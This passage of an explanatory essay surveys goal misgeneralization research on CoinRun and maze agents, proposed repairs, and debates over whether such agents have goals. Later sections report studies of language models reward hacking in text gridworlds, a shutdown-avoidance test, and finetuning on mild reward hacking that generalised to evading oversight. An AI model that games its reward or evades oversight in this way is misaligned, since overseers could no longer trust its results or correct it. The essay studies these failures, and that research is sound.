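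All five rules did better than never asking, and about equally well. But the agent asked at the wrong time, rarely when it came upon a coin in the middle of a level and most often after it had reached the far wall and found no coin.

This would be expected from an agent that is confidently wrong. Suppose it asks for help when its highest action probability is below 0.6, and it reaches a ledge with a coin on it. If its network hardly uses the coin, it treats the ledge like any other, gives jumping to the right a probability of 0.95, and doesn't ask. At the far wall, it may give no action a probability above 0.2, and so ask for help, because levels always ended there in training and it never learned what to do next. The actor's probabilities reflect uncertainty about which action to take, but not about which goal to pursue. ACE avoids this problem by keeping two candidate goals, which can conflict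 even when there is little uncertainty under either one.

Trinh and colleagues therefore tried to detect unusual observations directly, with a method called Deep SVDD. It trains a second network $f$ to squeeze observations from ordinary levels into as small a ball as possible. The anomaly score of a new observation $x$ is its distance from the centre $c$ of that ball,

$$s(x) = \lVert f(x) - c \rVert,$$

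and the agent asks when the score is too high. Applied to the raw image, this was barely better than the uncertainty rules, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. Applied to the activations in the second-to-last layer of the weak agent's network, it was clearly better, but the agent didn't ask more when a coin was in view.

Then came an awkward comparison. An agent that asked at random, with the same probability at every step, clearly beat all five uncertainty rules and did about as well as the best version of Deep SVDD. Random asking spreads the expert's help over the whole level. If an agent asks on 10% of steps and spends 20 steps near the coin, the chance that it asks at least once while it is there is

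$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

An agent that saves its questions for the far wall has often left the coin well behind by then.

To find out how much better asking the expert for help could work, the researchers trained two controllers directly on the random-coin levels to decide at each step whether the agent or the expert should act. This isn't a practical fix, because it requires training on the levels the agent is supposed to be unprepared for. Both controllers did far better than every other method, and better than the expert playing alone.

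But the two controllers had learned to ask in very different situations. The controller that saw the screen asked on 11.4% of steps when a coin was in view and never otherwise. The one that saw only the weak agent's internal activations asked on 6.1% of steps with a coin in view and on 13.4% without one. It mostly asked near ledges, which is a good strategy for a controller that can't tell where the coin is, because coins often lay on ledges in these levels.

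Trinh and colleagues suggest that the weak agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. Their result fits the camp team's finding that its critic had a near-zero response to coins, but it is indirect evidence. It concerns one late layer, where the network may have already discarded whatever it doesn't need for choosing an action, so an earlier layer could still represent the coin. A controller could also fail to find information that the layer does contain. A more direct test would be to train a small classifier on each layer to predict whether a coin is on the screen.

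A follow-up paper, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), extended the idea to 19 environments, 11 of them from Procgen. Danesh worked on it as an intern at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The expert is again absent during training, which makes it hard to choose how readily the agent should ask for help. The researchers therefore simulated the situation on the training levels, using the trained agent as the expert and a weaker agent, trained on only a few levels, as the novice.

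The study compared 23 methods and trained more than 2,600 policies for deciding when to ask for help. No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random, with the probability tuned beforehand, was again among the strongest. Simple uncertainty rules beat Deep SVDD in ten environments. This reverses the earlier CoinRun result, probably because this version of CoinRun makes the levels harder but doesn't move the coin. An agent facing an unfamiliar obstacle may well be unsure how to move, so its uncertainty is informative. These results concern capability failures and provide little evidence about agents with the wrong goal.

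Asking for help also requires an expert that already pursues the coin. In the 2024 study, the researchers trained the expert on levels with the coin in random places. If such levels are available, one could train the agent on them instead. The approach makes more sense when the expert is a person, but a person can't answer on a tenth of all time steps. The agent in the study didn't learn from the expert's answers, so it needed as much help on later levels as on earlier ones. Trinh and colleagues suggest using agents that do learn from the answers and handing control to the expert for longer at a time.

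### Choosing levels by regret

The third repair changes the training, on the assumption that levels separating the coin from the wall can occur in training but are so rare that the agent can ignore them. Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues call these "distinguishing" levels. Abdel Sadek, one of the two lead authors, had support from the ERA:AI Fellowship in Cambridge, and the team included David Krueger, a co-author of the original CoinRun paper.

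They had shown that training for average reward can settle on the proxy goal when distinguishing levels are rare enough. Their remedy is to train for low regret. The regret of an agent with policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ is the reward it could have earned there minus the reward it did earn:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V$ is the expected discounted reward. An imaginary adversary picks the levels where regret is highest, and training looks for the policy that does best against it:

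$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta}\, G(\pi;\theta)$$

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 mazes, 998 have the cheese in the corner and two have it elsewhere. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1, with no discounting for simplicity. One agent always goes to the corner, so it misses the cheese in two mazes. Another always goes to the cheese.

| | Goes to the corner | Goes to the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.998 | 1 |
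| Regret when the cheese is in the corner | 0 | 0 |
| Regret when the cheese is elsewhere | 1 | 0 |
| Highest regret on any maze | 1 | 0 |

If training stops within 0.01 of the best average, it may stop at the first agent, which is only 0.002 short. That agent's highest regret is as large as any agent's can be, so the adversary would give it only the two odd mazes until it learned to go to the cheese.

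The theorem generalizes this. If training finds a policy whose maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, then the policy's average reward on any mixture of levels is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. This is because a policy that can see the whole level can in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. The trained policy's regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, and so is its average regret on any mixture.

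A CoinRun agent sees only part of the level, and two levels that look the same at the start may require different moves, so there may be no policy that is perfect on both. The researchers extend the theorem to such games, but the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on the unavoidable regret. They also assume that the reward is still correct on the rare levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing levels by lowest reward instead of highest regret, but the agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels. In most runs, about 80% of the adversary's levels were unsolvable because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, against about 18% of ordinary training levels. Using regret avoids this problem because no agent can do better than zero on an unsolvable maze, so the regret there is zero.

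### From the theorem to the mazes

No real adversary can check every possible maze, so the methods in the experiments keep a store of 4,096 levels. They regularly generate new levels, estimate the agent's regret on each, and keep the ones where it is highest. The agent trains only on stored levels. In the example above, 100,000 generated mazes would include about 200 with the cheese out of the corner. If the agent has high regret on those and almost none on the rest, all 200 stay in the store. They then make up about 5% of it, compared with 0.2% of the generated mazes. The methods also replay high-regret levels more often, which further raises their share of training.

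The researchers compared two such methods with standard training. Robust prioritized level replay (PLR) can only keep levels that the generator produces. ACCEL also makes edited copies of stored levels, such as by moving a wall or the mouse's starting point. They paired each method with two ways of estimating regret. The practical one treats the highest reward the agent has earned on a level as the maximum possible. The other calculates the true maximum by finding the shortest routes, which is feasible in a small maze but not in most real tasks.

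In the corner maze and in keys and chests, standard training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the intended goal, a much higher share than the 2% that made a large difference in CoinRun. Every regret-based method produced agents that went for the cheese when it was out of the corner on just 1% of levels.

The strongest combination, ACCEL with the true best reward, worked at every non-zero share the researchers tried, down to one maze in 100,000 with the cheese elsewhere. A run of 200 million steps generates roughly 1.6 million mazes, so that share is only about 16 mazes. ACCEL could exploit so few because it copies them. When there were none, the agents misgeneralized unless ACCEL's edits could move the cheese.

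In a third game, "cheese on a dish", the cheese and a dish shared a square in most training mazes. Standard training needed only about 1% distinguishing levels in this game. The size of the effect was partly due to how the agent's input was designed, which showed the dish six times and the cheese once. When the input showed the dish only once, even standard training worked fairly well with rare distinguishing levels. Standard training for 1.5 billion steps achieved less than most of the regret-based methods did in 200 million.

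The worst failure was in keys and chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than standard training. The estimate relies on the agent having already scored well on a level by chance, which is unlikely in the distinguishing levels because chests are scarce there. Suppose a maze has three chests, but the agent has never opened more than one there and now opens one every time. The true regret is about 2, ignoring discounting, but the estimate is 1 − 1 = 0, so the method discards a maze the agent still needs to train on.

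When the researchers placed the cheese in each open square of one corner maze in turn, some of the agents failed to get it in certain squares.

The extra training time per run is modest. In the two cheese games, standard training took about 40 minutes on one A100 GPU, and the regret-based methods took about 80. The whole study was far larger than a student replication would be, using about 1,200 GPU-hours for the main experiments and roughly 2,700 for the rest.

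Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that the approach should improve as AI does, because more capable AI would make the adversary better at finding or inventing the rare levels. This holds only if the adversary can reach such levels and the reward on them is correct. Where no available training level separates the two goals, the researchers point to asking for help as an alternative.

The tests of regret-based training used simplified mazes, so whether it would repair the CoinRun agent is still unknown. No new repair for these games seems to have appeared in 2026. That year's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* predicts which goals an agent will learn but doesn't correct them. A designer could use such predictions to choose which feature to vary before training starts, but so far the method covers only the colours and shapes of objects in a maze, whereas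 the CoinRun agent's proxy was a direction.

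## Whether these agents have goals, and what that says about inner alignment

Researchers who try to repair the CoinRun agent assume that it has the wrong goal. But a network that turns pixels into button presses might run to the right without pursuing any goal. "Goal misgeneralization" would then be too grand a term for a reflex that no longer works, and the experiment would matter less to inner alignment. The conference version of the paper by Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal way to distinguish the two cases.

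### Agents and devices

The definition uses Orseau's method, as David Krueger had suggested. The method compares two explanations of a path $\tau$ that a program has taken. Either the program is an agent pursuing some reward $R$, or it is a "device" following a fixed rule $d$, such as "turn left at every wall". Nobody knows beforehand which reward or which rule it might be, so each explanation is a weighted average over many candidates, called a mixture:

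$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} \eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\,p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} \eta_{\text{dev}}(d)\,p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)$$

Here $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would take the path $\tau$. The prior $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ is the weight that $R$ gets before anyone has seen the path. The device formula works the same way.

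A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward on the test levels is low and, on average over its paths $\tau$ there, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. A researcher can then work out which goals are most likely, because the probability of each goal $R$ given the path is proportional to $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$.

Langosco and colleagues tried this out on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, where a program can move up, down, left or right:

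1. For the agent explanation, treat every accessible square as a possible goal, all equally likely. Assume that the agent heads for its goal but makes a random move with probability $\varepsilon$, and average over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1.
2. For the device explanation, assume that the device sees only what kind of square is in front of it (empty, wall, start or goal) and has a fixed response to each kind. Four kinds of square and four moves allow $4^4 = 256$ rules. Treat them as equally likely, and allow for random moves in the same way.
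3. Compute both probabilities for a path and compare them.

The results are negative logarithms, so a lower score means a better explanation. Write $A$ for the agent score and $D$ for the device score. If the two explanations are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{A - D}}$$

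| Path | $A$ | $D$ | Probability of an agent, from these scores | Published probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | above 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | above 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.047 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | above 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

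For the misgeneralizing path, $A - D = -15.9$, so the agent explanation is about 8 million times as likely as the device explanation. For the wandering path, $A - D = 3$, which gives $1/(1 + e^3) \approx 0.047$. The published value of 0.0674 corresponds to a difference of about 2.6, which is possible if 72 and 69 are rounded.

The wandering path's scores also show that it has little pattern to explain. Fifty random choices among four moves have a probability of $4^{-50}$, whose negative natural logarithm is 69.3. The device explanation therefore does no better than guessing, and is preferred only because the agent explanation does slightly worse.

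The definition sorts the four cases as intended, but they are easy cases. Scripts generated all the paths, and the misgeneralizing path is just the shortest route to a fixed square. Langosco and colleagues didn't compute the two mixtures for the CoinRun agents or any other network they trained. They say that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. One version of the method would require training a new network for each candidate reward and observing how it behaves. A CoinRun run takes 30 GPU-hours, so 100 candidates would take 3,000 GPU-hours.

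### How low is low?

The definition also requires low reward, without specifying what counts as low. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, call it "semi-formal" for this reason. The missing threshold makes the standard CoinRun agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested hard to classify. It got the coin on 59% of the levels where the coin was placed randomly, for an average reward of 5.9 out of 10. That is low compared with its training reward, but slightly higher than that of their baseline, which moved right at random.

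Marklund and colleagues propose two reference points of their own. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is what the designer gets if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the value of a course of events unrelated to anything the designer wants, such as a Minecraft world of random blocks where a city used to be. Performance $V$ is "$\eta$-catastrophic" if

$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1 - \eta) V^{\emptyset}$$

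In their gridworld example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so any performance of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic.

CoinRun has no negative rewards, and a game that nobody plays yields no reward, so its baseline value is 0. By this standard, even an agent that never touches a coin does no harm. CoinRun has none of the very bad states that Langosco and colleagues worry about, so it can show an agent failing to do something useful but not destroying something valuable.

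Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid the mixtures. They check that an agent still plays well on ordinary levels, then score how well it pursues the proxy goal on the unusual levels, without ever training on that score. If the agent earns little true reward but a high proxy score, incompetence is unlikely to be the explanation. The researchers have to guess the proxy, which is easy for a corner but hard for keys and chests. For keys and chests, they counted the keys the mouse was carrying. The test mazes had at most three reachable chests, so a mouse with more than three keys was probably putting too much effort into collecting them.

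### Running right as a habit

A sceptic could say that the CoinRun agent has a habit of going right, and that calling this a goal adds nothing. The gridworld method shows how much the answer can depend on the surroundings. Suppose a program starts near the middle of an empty corridor of 20 squares and moves ten squares to its right-hand end. Only one of the 20 possible goals predicts every move, so the agent explanation gets a weight of 1/20. But a quarter of the device rules say "if the next square is empty, go right", so the device explanation gets 1/4. Both allow equally for random moves, so the probability of an agent is about

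$$\frac{1/20}{1/20 + 1/4} \approx 0.17$$

A path counts as goal-directed only if it has turns that a simple rule would get wrong, so a straight run to the right counts as a habit.

CoinRun is somewhere in between. A program that only pressed right would soon fall into a chasm, so the agent needs skills that respond to what is on the screen. But a more complicated device could have those skills too. In the general formula, a device can be any policy, including the trained network itself. This means some device will always fit the behaviour perfectly, so the classification depends on how heavily the prior penalizes complicated devices.

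The permeable-wall test doesn't remove this objection. It ruled out the wall as the actor's destination and left "move right", which has no destination and so looks even more like a habit. Langosco and colleagues use "goal" for any optimizing behaviour, not just reaching a particular state, and one can write down a reward for every step to the right. But on CoinRun levels, an agent maximizing that reward would take much the same actions as one with a well-developed habit of moving right.

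The maze agents are better evidence of a goal. The mouse takes the route to the top right corner even when it first leads down or left, which a rule about the next square can't explain. The word "goal" is therefore most open to question in CoinRun, the most famous of the experiments.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) gives a practical reason why the label matters. It describes a hypothetical agent that separately learns a model of how the world responds to its actions and a model of how much reward each situation brings. A better world model would normally reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is biased, a better world model makes the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong thing. Methods that usually improve generalization could then be useless or harmful.

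The argument is sound for an agent built this way, but it is unclear whether it applies to the CoinRun network, because nobody has found two such parts in it. The critic estimates future reward, but the actor doesn't use that estimate during play.

Capability failures and goal misgeneralization can be hard to separate, even in agents that explicitly set themselves targets. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the distinction "a sensible abstraction from a behavioral standpoint", but studies such agents in terms of two other mistakes. They can propose a target that makes no sense, or wrongly believe that they can reach one. Correcting the second mistake reduces both kinds of failure, because an agent that judges its own abilities better picks fewer bad targets.

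### Goals without search

Langosco and colleagues treat mesa-optimization as a separate issue from goal misgeneralization, and their work neither demonstrates nor addresses it. For example, a forecasting system that is a mesa-optimizer could have the right goal but pursue it by unacceptable means, such as making its own predictions come true. They add that the two problems would be equivalent under a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization, and that they chose a term that doesn't depend on any notion of optimization.

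Ngo and colleagues offer a middle way between reflexes and explicit search. For them, a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it meets three conditions:

- It represents outcomes that its behaviour could influence.
- It represents predictions about which plans lead to which outcomes.
- It consistently uses these to choose actions that it predicts will bring about the outcomes it favours.

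The CoinRun agents may partly meet the first condition, since researchers have found features for coins, enemies and buzzsaws. There is no comparable evidence for the other two. Ngo and colleagues say the extent to which existing agents of this kind do such planning is an important open question.

### An ambiguous lesson, or a mistake

Another objection is that the agent made no error. The coin was at the end wall in every training level, so the agent had no way to learn which of the two mattered. The researchers then moved the coin for testing and counted it as a failure when the agent went to the wall instead.

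Langosco and colleagues largely accept the premise. They say that the rewards in their CoinRun and maze experiments are underspecified, meaning that several different rules fit the training data equally well. Goal misgeneralization is then unavoidable unless the network's biases happen to match what the designers want. Their comparison with inverse reinforcement learning distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. Some pairs of goals never lead to different choices, such as collecting coins worth 10 points and collecting coins worth 20. Other pairs, such as reaching the coin and reaching the wall, would lead to different choices, but only in situations that nobody has tried.

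*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states this point as a lemma. If the training situations are ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that competently pursues the other goal in new situations. The lemma establishes that ambiguity creates this risk, but it does not show how likely a network is to learn the unintended goal.

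So the objection is right about the agent, but it doesn't help the designer, who wanted an agent that collects coins, correctly rewarded it for collecting them, and still got one that leaves them behind.

The objection also doesn't apply to every experiment, because in some the training data did distinguish the two goals, but too weakly or too rarely to change what the agent learned. In keys and chests, collecting keys never matched the reward perfectly, even in training. When the cheese could be in various places near the corner, location was an imperfect guide, but agents still used it. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, standard training produced the wrong goal even when several percent of the training levels distinguished it from the right one.

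### Cheese anywhere in the corner

Alex Turner objects to the idea that the maze network his team studied learned one wrong goal. He accepts that an agent trained with the cheese always in a single corner square learned to go to that square. But his team's network had trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5 by 5 region. His argument goes like this:

1. People often describe training as selecting the policies that earn the most reward, with the network's biases breaking ties between them.
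2. With the cheese always in one square, "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" do tie.
3. With the cheese anywhere in the region, they don't. A mouse that goes to the corner and stops there will miss the cheese in many training mazes.
4. If reward came first and biases only broke ties, training should therefore have produced a mouse that always goes to the cheese.
5. It didn't. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

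Turner concludes, in line with shard theory, that the network learned several goals, some of which wouldn't maximize reward on their own. Mini and colleagues likewise infer that the network hasn't learned just one "misgeneralizing" goal.

The fourth step is the weak one. A mouse that heads for the top right region and then looks for cheese would earn full reward in training, as would one that always seeks cheese. Turner had predicted roughly this two-part behaviour before seeing the results. The argument rules out "go to the corner" as a complete description of what the network learned, but it doesn't rule out a policy that goes to the corner region first and then seeks cheese.

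One reader asked whether anyone held the view Turner was attacking. The reader argued that if training put reward strictly first, it would nearly always produce a network that had memorized its training data, and hardly anyone predicts that. The reader thought it obvious that biases do more than break ties, and accepted most of Turner's conclusion but denied that it was new.

Another critic pointed out that a mouse influenced by several factors could still be acting optimally for some reward function. The maze team had sketched one such function. The mouse would get more reward the closer it was to the top right corner, plus a constant amount while on the same square as the cheese. Later rewards would count for less, and the mouse would act as if the episode continued after it reached the cheese. This could explain the two strongest effects in the team's statistics, though the team doubted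 that it would match the data in detail.

Turner answered that one can nearly always find a suitable reward function afterwards, but that the set of rewards that fit the training data is too large to predict behaviour beforehand. It includes a function that rewards reaching the cheese in every training maze and only the bottom left square everywhere else. He admitted that his own account was informal, but thought it better to be informal and right than formal and wrong. A participant who had defended the use of such sets agreed that they don't predict how a network will generalize, but complained that Turner's "motivations" were too loosely defined for anyone to tell whether he was right. Turner replied that only his hypothesis was informal, and that anyone could check the predictions he had made from it. He agreed that shard theory in general needed more precision.

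We would learn more from two proposed experiments than from further argument. Turner suggested keeping 25 possible squares for the cheese but scattering them across the maze, and thought there was a good chance this would produce a mouse that seeks cheese everywhere. A sceptic expected that Dreamer, a stronger learning algorithm, would find the cheese more often in new mazes even with the original training, and offered to bet on it. If the sceptic is right, the mixture of goals may result from a weak learning algorithm rather than being a general feature of trained agents.

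The dispute also affects the formal definition. Its last step assumes that the agent has a goal and infers a probability for each possible one. If the mouse is drawn to both the cheese and the corner, the best-fitting single goal may describe neither tendency well.

### From toy games to arguments about advanced AI

The CoinRun result is an inner alignment failure in the broad sense. Later authors have used the work to support larger claims, some of which go well beyond what the experiments showed.

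Ngo and colleagues are among the more careful. Their position paper argues that very capable AI systems, if people train them as they train today's, could learn misaligned goals and seek power to achieve them. To illustrate goal misgeneralization they use keys and chests rather than CoinRun, and they call it a toy environment. (They write that most of the keys were useless in the test. In the original experiment it was half.)

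They give three reasons why training might reinforce misaligned goals:

- The reward may be wrong in the same way across many tasks.
- The system may come to care about the feedback mechanism itself, such as the number that a supervisor records.
- Something in the environment may happen to go along with reward.

Only the last of these draws on the game experiments. Ngo and colleagues expect wider training to remove many such coincidences, but not all. Many real tasks require resources, for example, so training could consistently reinforce acquiring them. The keys fit this worry well because they were a useful resource in training, and the agent kept collecting them when it had more than enough.

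The games support only the argument's starting point, that a correct reward doesn't guarantee the intended goal. The argument also requires that the system plans towards goals it represents internally, that those goals apply far outside its training, and that it sees power as a means to them. The paper supports these further steps with other evidence and with reasoning that it describes as partly informal.

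*Institutional AI* (2026) goes too far when it calls goal misgeneralization studies the "most direct empirical evidence for spontaneous goal emergence". The experimenters applied their formal test of goal-directedness only to scripted paths, and the CoinRun actor's behaviour fits a well-developed habit about as well as it fits a goal.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the result to explain how an AI model can become misaligned even when nobody has specified the wrong goal. It describes the agent as ignoring the coin and going to where the coin used to be. That description fits the critic better than the actor, which ran straight through that spot when it could get past the wall. The simplification does little harm in a short box for a general audience, but it makes the behaviour sound more like the pursuit of a definite target than it was.

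### Language-model agents and the return to gridworlds

In 2026, researchers were applying the same vocabulary to agents built on language models. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of such systems, defines goal misgeneralization separately from specification gaming, in which an agent optimizes a stated measure while violating the spirit of the task. It warns that over a long series of actions, a small difference between the intended and learned objectives can affect many decisions before anyone notices. But its example is feedback that rewards the appearance of correctness, where the fault is in the reward itself.

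The survey also considers process reward models, which score each step of a system's reasoning instead of only the final answer. The evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics, where a checker can judge each step separately. This evidence doesn't show that they would detect an agent that performs every step competently but pursues the wrong overall objective. The CoinRun agent would be hard to catch this way because it makes each jump well.

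Çağatan and Zhao's text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, which came out of the AI safety research programme SPAR, are the most direct link back to the older game experiments. Çağatan and Zhao study reward hacking, where an agent exploits a misspecified reward. They call the reward the agent receives the "observed reward" and the gridworlds' hidden performance score the "hidden reward".

Four models first played without training on the games. They saw the grid, their position and the available moves, but no description of the task. In one game, a short cut crosses a square that brings a punishment only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini took the short cut whether or not the supervisor was there, and averaged 28.09 in observed reward but 13.39 in hidden reward. In another game, a boat is meant to go round a track and gets points for crossing arrows. GPT-5-mini stepped on and off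 the same arrow, and kept doing so even after writing in its reasoning that it was going back and forth.

"Hacking" is a slightly harsh word for this, since the models hadn't been told what to do. When Çağatan and Zhao told one model in the boat game to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96, so much of its failure came from not knowing the task. But another model reached 48.42 without any instructions.

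The researchers then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward. Before training, these models did badly on both measures. Afterwards, the 14-billion-parameter model earned about 40 in observed reward and 25 in hidden reward in the supervisor game. In the boat game, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters earned about 22 in observed reward and almost nothing in hidden reward. The untrained model that did complete laps had an observed reward of about 24, so the reward hardly distinguished between racing and stepping back and forth. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to a lack of exploration. They argue that the models were competent enough to find a rewarding trick at once, and then never tried anything better. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the failure.

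These results concern a different problem from CoinRun's, as a comparison of four cases makes clear:

| Behaviour | Reward correct? | Reward earned | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained model steps on and off one arrow | No | High in training | Reward hacking |
| A trained model walks into water instead of to the goal | Yes | Low in training | Failure to learn the task |
| An untrained model walks into lava because it misjudges its position | Yes | Low | Capability failure |
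| The CoinRun agent runs past the coin | Yes | High in training, lower on new levels | Goal misgeneralization |

The model that walks into the water is the most similar to CoinRun, because it heads for the wrong thing even though the reward is correct. In that game, both water and the goal end the episode, and the model loses a point for every step. Models that died quickly lost fewer points than models that wandered about, so training reinforced walking into the water. But this was already a poor strategy in training, whereas a proxy goal produces the intended behaviour in training and departs from it only later.

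Behaviour alone can mislead observers about an agent's goal. In a game that tests whether agents resist being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well on the hidden measure, apparently because it accepted interruption. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch-off square, marked "I", for an item to collect. After being shut down, it concluded that it must have picked the item up. Someone who saw only its moves would have wrongly credited it with a safe disposition. The CoinRun agent produces no written reasoning, so researchers had to move coins and open walls to find out why it behaved as it did.

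*supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on fairly harmless examples of reward hacking went on to hack rewards on other tasks, in ways that required causing serious harm and evading oversight. This is a failure of generalization, but unlike in CoinRun, the training examples already contained a milder form of the unwanted behaviour. In CoinRun's training levels, every rewarded run ended as the designers wanted, with the agent touching the coin.

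## Why the projects suited newcomers, and what their authors did next

A handful of people with little money ran several of the experiments in this debate, some of them within weeks. Five of the projects came out of training programmes:

| Project | Programme and time | People | Advice | Computing | Reused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the coin, 2021 | AI Safety Camp, four months part-time | Three members, two collaborators | Shah and Hubinger | About 30 GPU-hours a run | Procgen, public training code | Workshop paper, then ICML paper |
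| Simulated CoinRun, 2021 | AI Safety Camp, four months part-time | Four members | None listed | Training a simulator of the game | CoinRun | Talk, unfinished draft |
| Maze network, 2023 | MATS, then further months | Turner, two participants, an independent researcher | Turner | One retraining, as a check | Langosco's maze agents | Forum posts, then a paper |
| Source of the maze failure, 2023 | ARENA, about a week of a six-week course | Betley | Joseph Bloom and Paul Colognese | No training | The same maze agents | Forum post |
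| Treechop, 2024 | BlueDot Impact, four weeks | Andrews | Weekly feedback meetings | An hour on an ordinary processor | Procgen, the 2021 team's code | New game, experiment not run |

The figure of one week for the ARENA project is an estimate. The 2023 course ran from 22 May to 30 June, and O'Rourke and McDougall list 24 days of taught material, which leaves about six working days. Several participants kept working on their projects long after the course.

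These people were new or fairly new to alignment research, but most had done technical work before. Betley had been a software developer, and Sharkey already had a research grant. Jack Koch had a mathematics degree from Yale and had worked on AI safety since graduating in 2019, according to Koch's personal page, *Jack Koch*.

### The price of a run

Each CoinRun agent took Langosco and colleagues about 30 hours on one V100, a data-centre GPU. That works out at

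$$\frac{200{,}000{,}000 \text{ steps}}{30 \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds}} \approx 1{,}850 \text{ steps per second}$$

or, at a hundred or so steps a level, around 18 levels every second.

Langosco and colleagues don't give a price, but Andrews's budget for Treechop implies £1.50 an hour for a V100. At that rate:

| Experiment | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One CoinRun agent | 30 | £45 |
| A sweep of six agents, each with a different share of misplaced coins | 180 | £270 |
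| Ten agents with different random seeds | 300 | £450 |
| The 15 maze agents with different cheese regions | 450 | £675 |

These are 2024 prices for successful runs only. An inexperienced team will also pay for runs with bugs, which it may not notice until a day later. A sweep of six runs takes seven and a half days on a single GPU.

Even so, people's time would have cost far more than the GPUs. If the three members of the 2021 team each worked ten hours a week for 17 weeks, they put in about 510 hours. MATS was paying its participants the equivalent of $30 to $50 an hour, according to a comment on Holton and Yagudin's assessment of AI Safety Camp. At $30 an hour, the team's time would have cost $15,300, not counting the collaborators and advisers.

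Some later studies cost less to run, and others cost more. The Bath study's training runs were much shorter and would cost about £1 each at the same rate. The study of regret-based training used about 3,900 GPU-hours in all, which would cost £5,850 even at the price of a V100, a slower GPU than the ones it used. A student could pay for a study like Bath's out of pocket, but the regret-based kind needs a grant or a university cluster.

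### Which advantages mattered

Free game code explains why the projects in the table could start at all, but not why some got further than others, since it helped all of them. Andrews, who didn't have DeepMind's code for the tree gridworld, spent much of a four-week project writing a replacement.

A ready-made question is less of an advantage than it seems. The CoinRun team got its question from Hubinger's posts, but everyone else who read them had the same question, and 21 months passed before anybody published an answer. Hubinger had left open which game to use, and Sharkey later suggested one. Andrews also had a ready-made question but ran out of time, while Turner's team came up with most of its own questions and got results quickly.

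Of the reasons these projects suited newcomers, the small edit has the best evidence. The CoinRun team only had to move the coin and, later, make one wall permeable. Sharkey's own team at the same camp had the same game, the same four months and some of the same people, but it had to train a neural network to imitate CoinRun before it could study its question, and the imitation never got very good. This is the closest the cases come to a controlled comparison, though Sharkey's team had also picked a harder question.

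A small edit also lets a team find out early if its idea is wrong. If the agent had gone for the misplaced coin, the team would have known after one run, which cost about £45, and could have tried another game. The simulator team had to do most of its work before it could tell whether its approach was any good.

A beginner can see on video that an agent runs past a coin, without needing statistics, and can notice a broken experiment at once. But video can also hide a broken experiment. In the test with the yellow gem and the red line, anybody watching the full-size video would have seen a clear red line in levels where it had vanished from the agent's smaller image. The CoinRun team also couldn't tell from video whether the actor was heading for the wall or just heading right.

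Trained checkpoints made the second wave of projects practical for newcomers, as the small edit had for the first. Langosco's 15 maze agents took about 450 GPU-hours to train, and the MATS team and Betley could use them without training their own. Betley could spend the whole week-long project studying the network's internals instead of using the first day and a quarter to train it. But several studies now depend on a few training runs by one person, so they share any quirks of those runs.

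Senior advice is the hardest advantage to judge, because nearly every project had some. Shah and Hubinger had both thought about this exact experiment for years, and presumably saved the CoinRun team from some dead ends. But we can't tell from the advisers' names how many hours they gave, and good advisers may choose projects that are already promising.

### The other teams at the 2021 camp

All of this reasoning starts from a project that worked. A better check is to look at everybody who attended the same camp. AI Safety Camp's summary, published shortly after the 2021 camp ended, describes six teams:

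| Question | Outside help | Where things stood |
|---|---|---|
| Does a trained agent pursue the coin? | Langosco | Paper out, workshop acceptance |
| What do a CoinRun agent's neurons respond to? | None listed | Early results from a blurry simulator |
| Does sorting neurons into groups make a network easier to understand? | One collaborator | Out of time before the parts fitted together |
| Can a reputation system stop selfish agents from using up a shared resource? | None listed | Talk given, no result in the summary |
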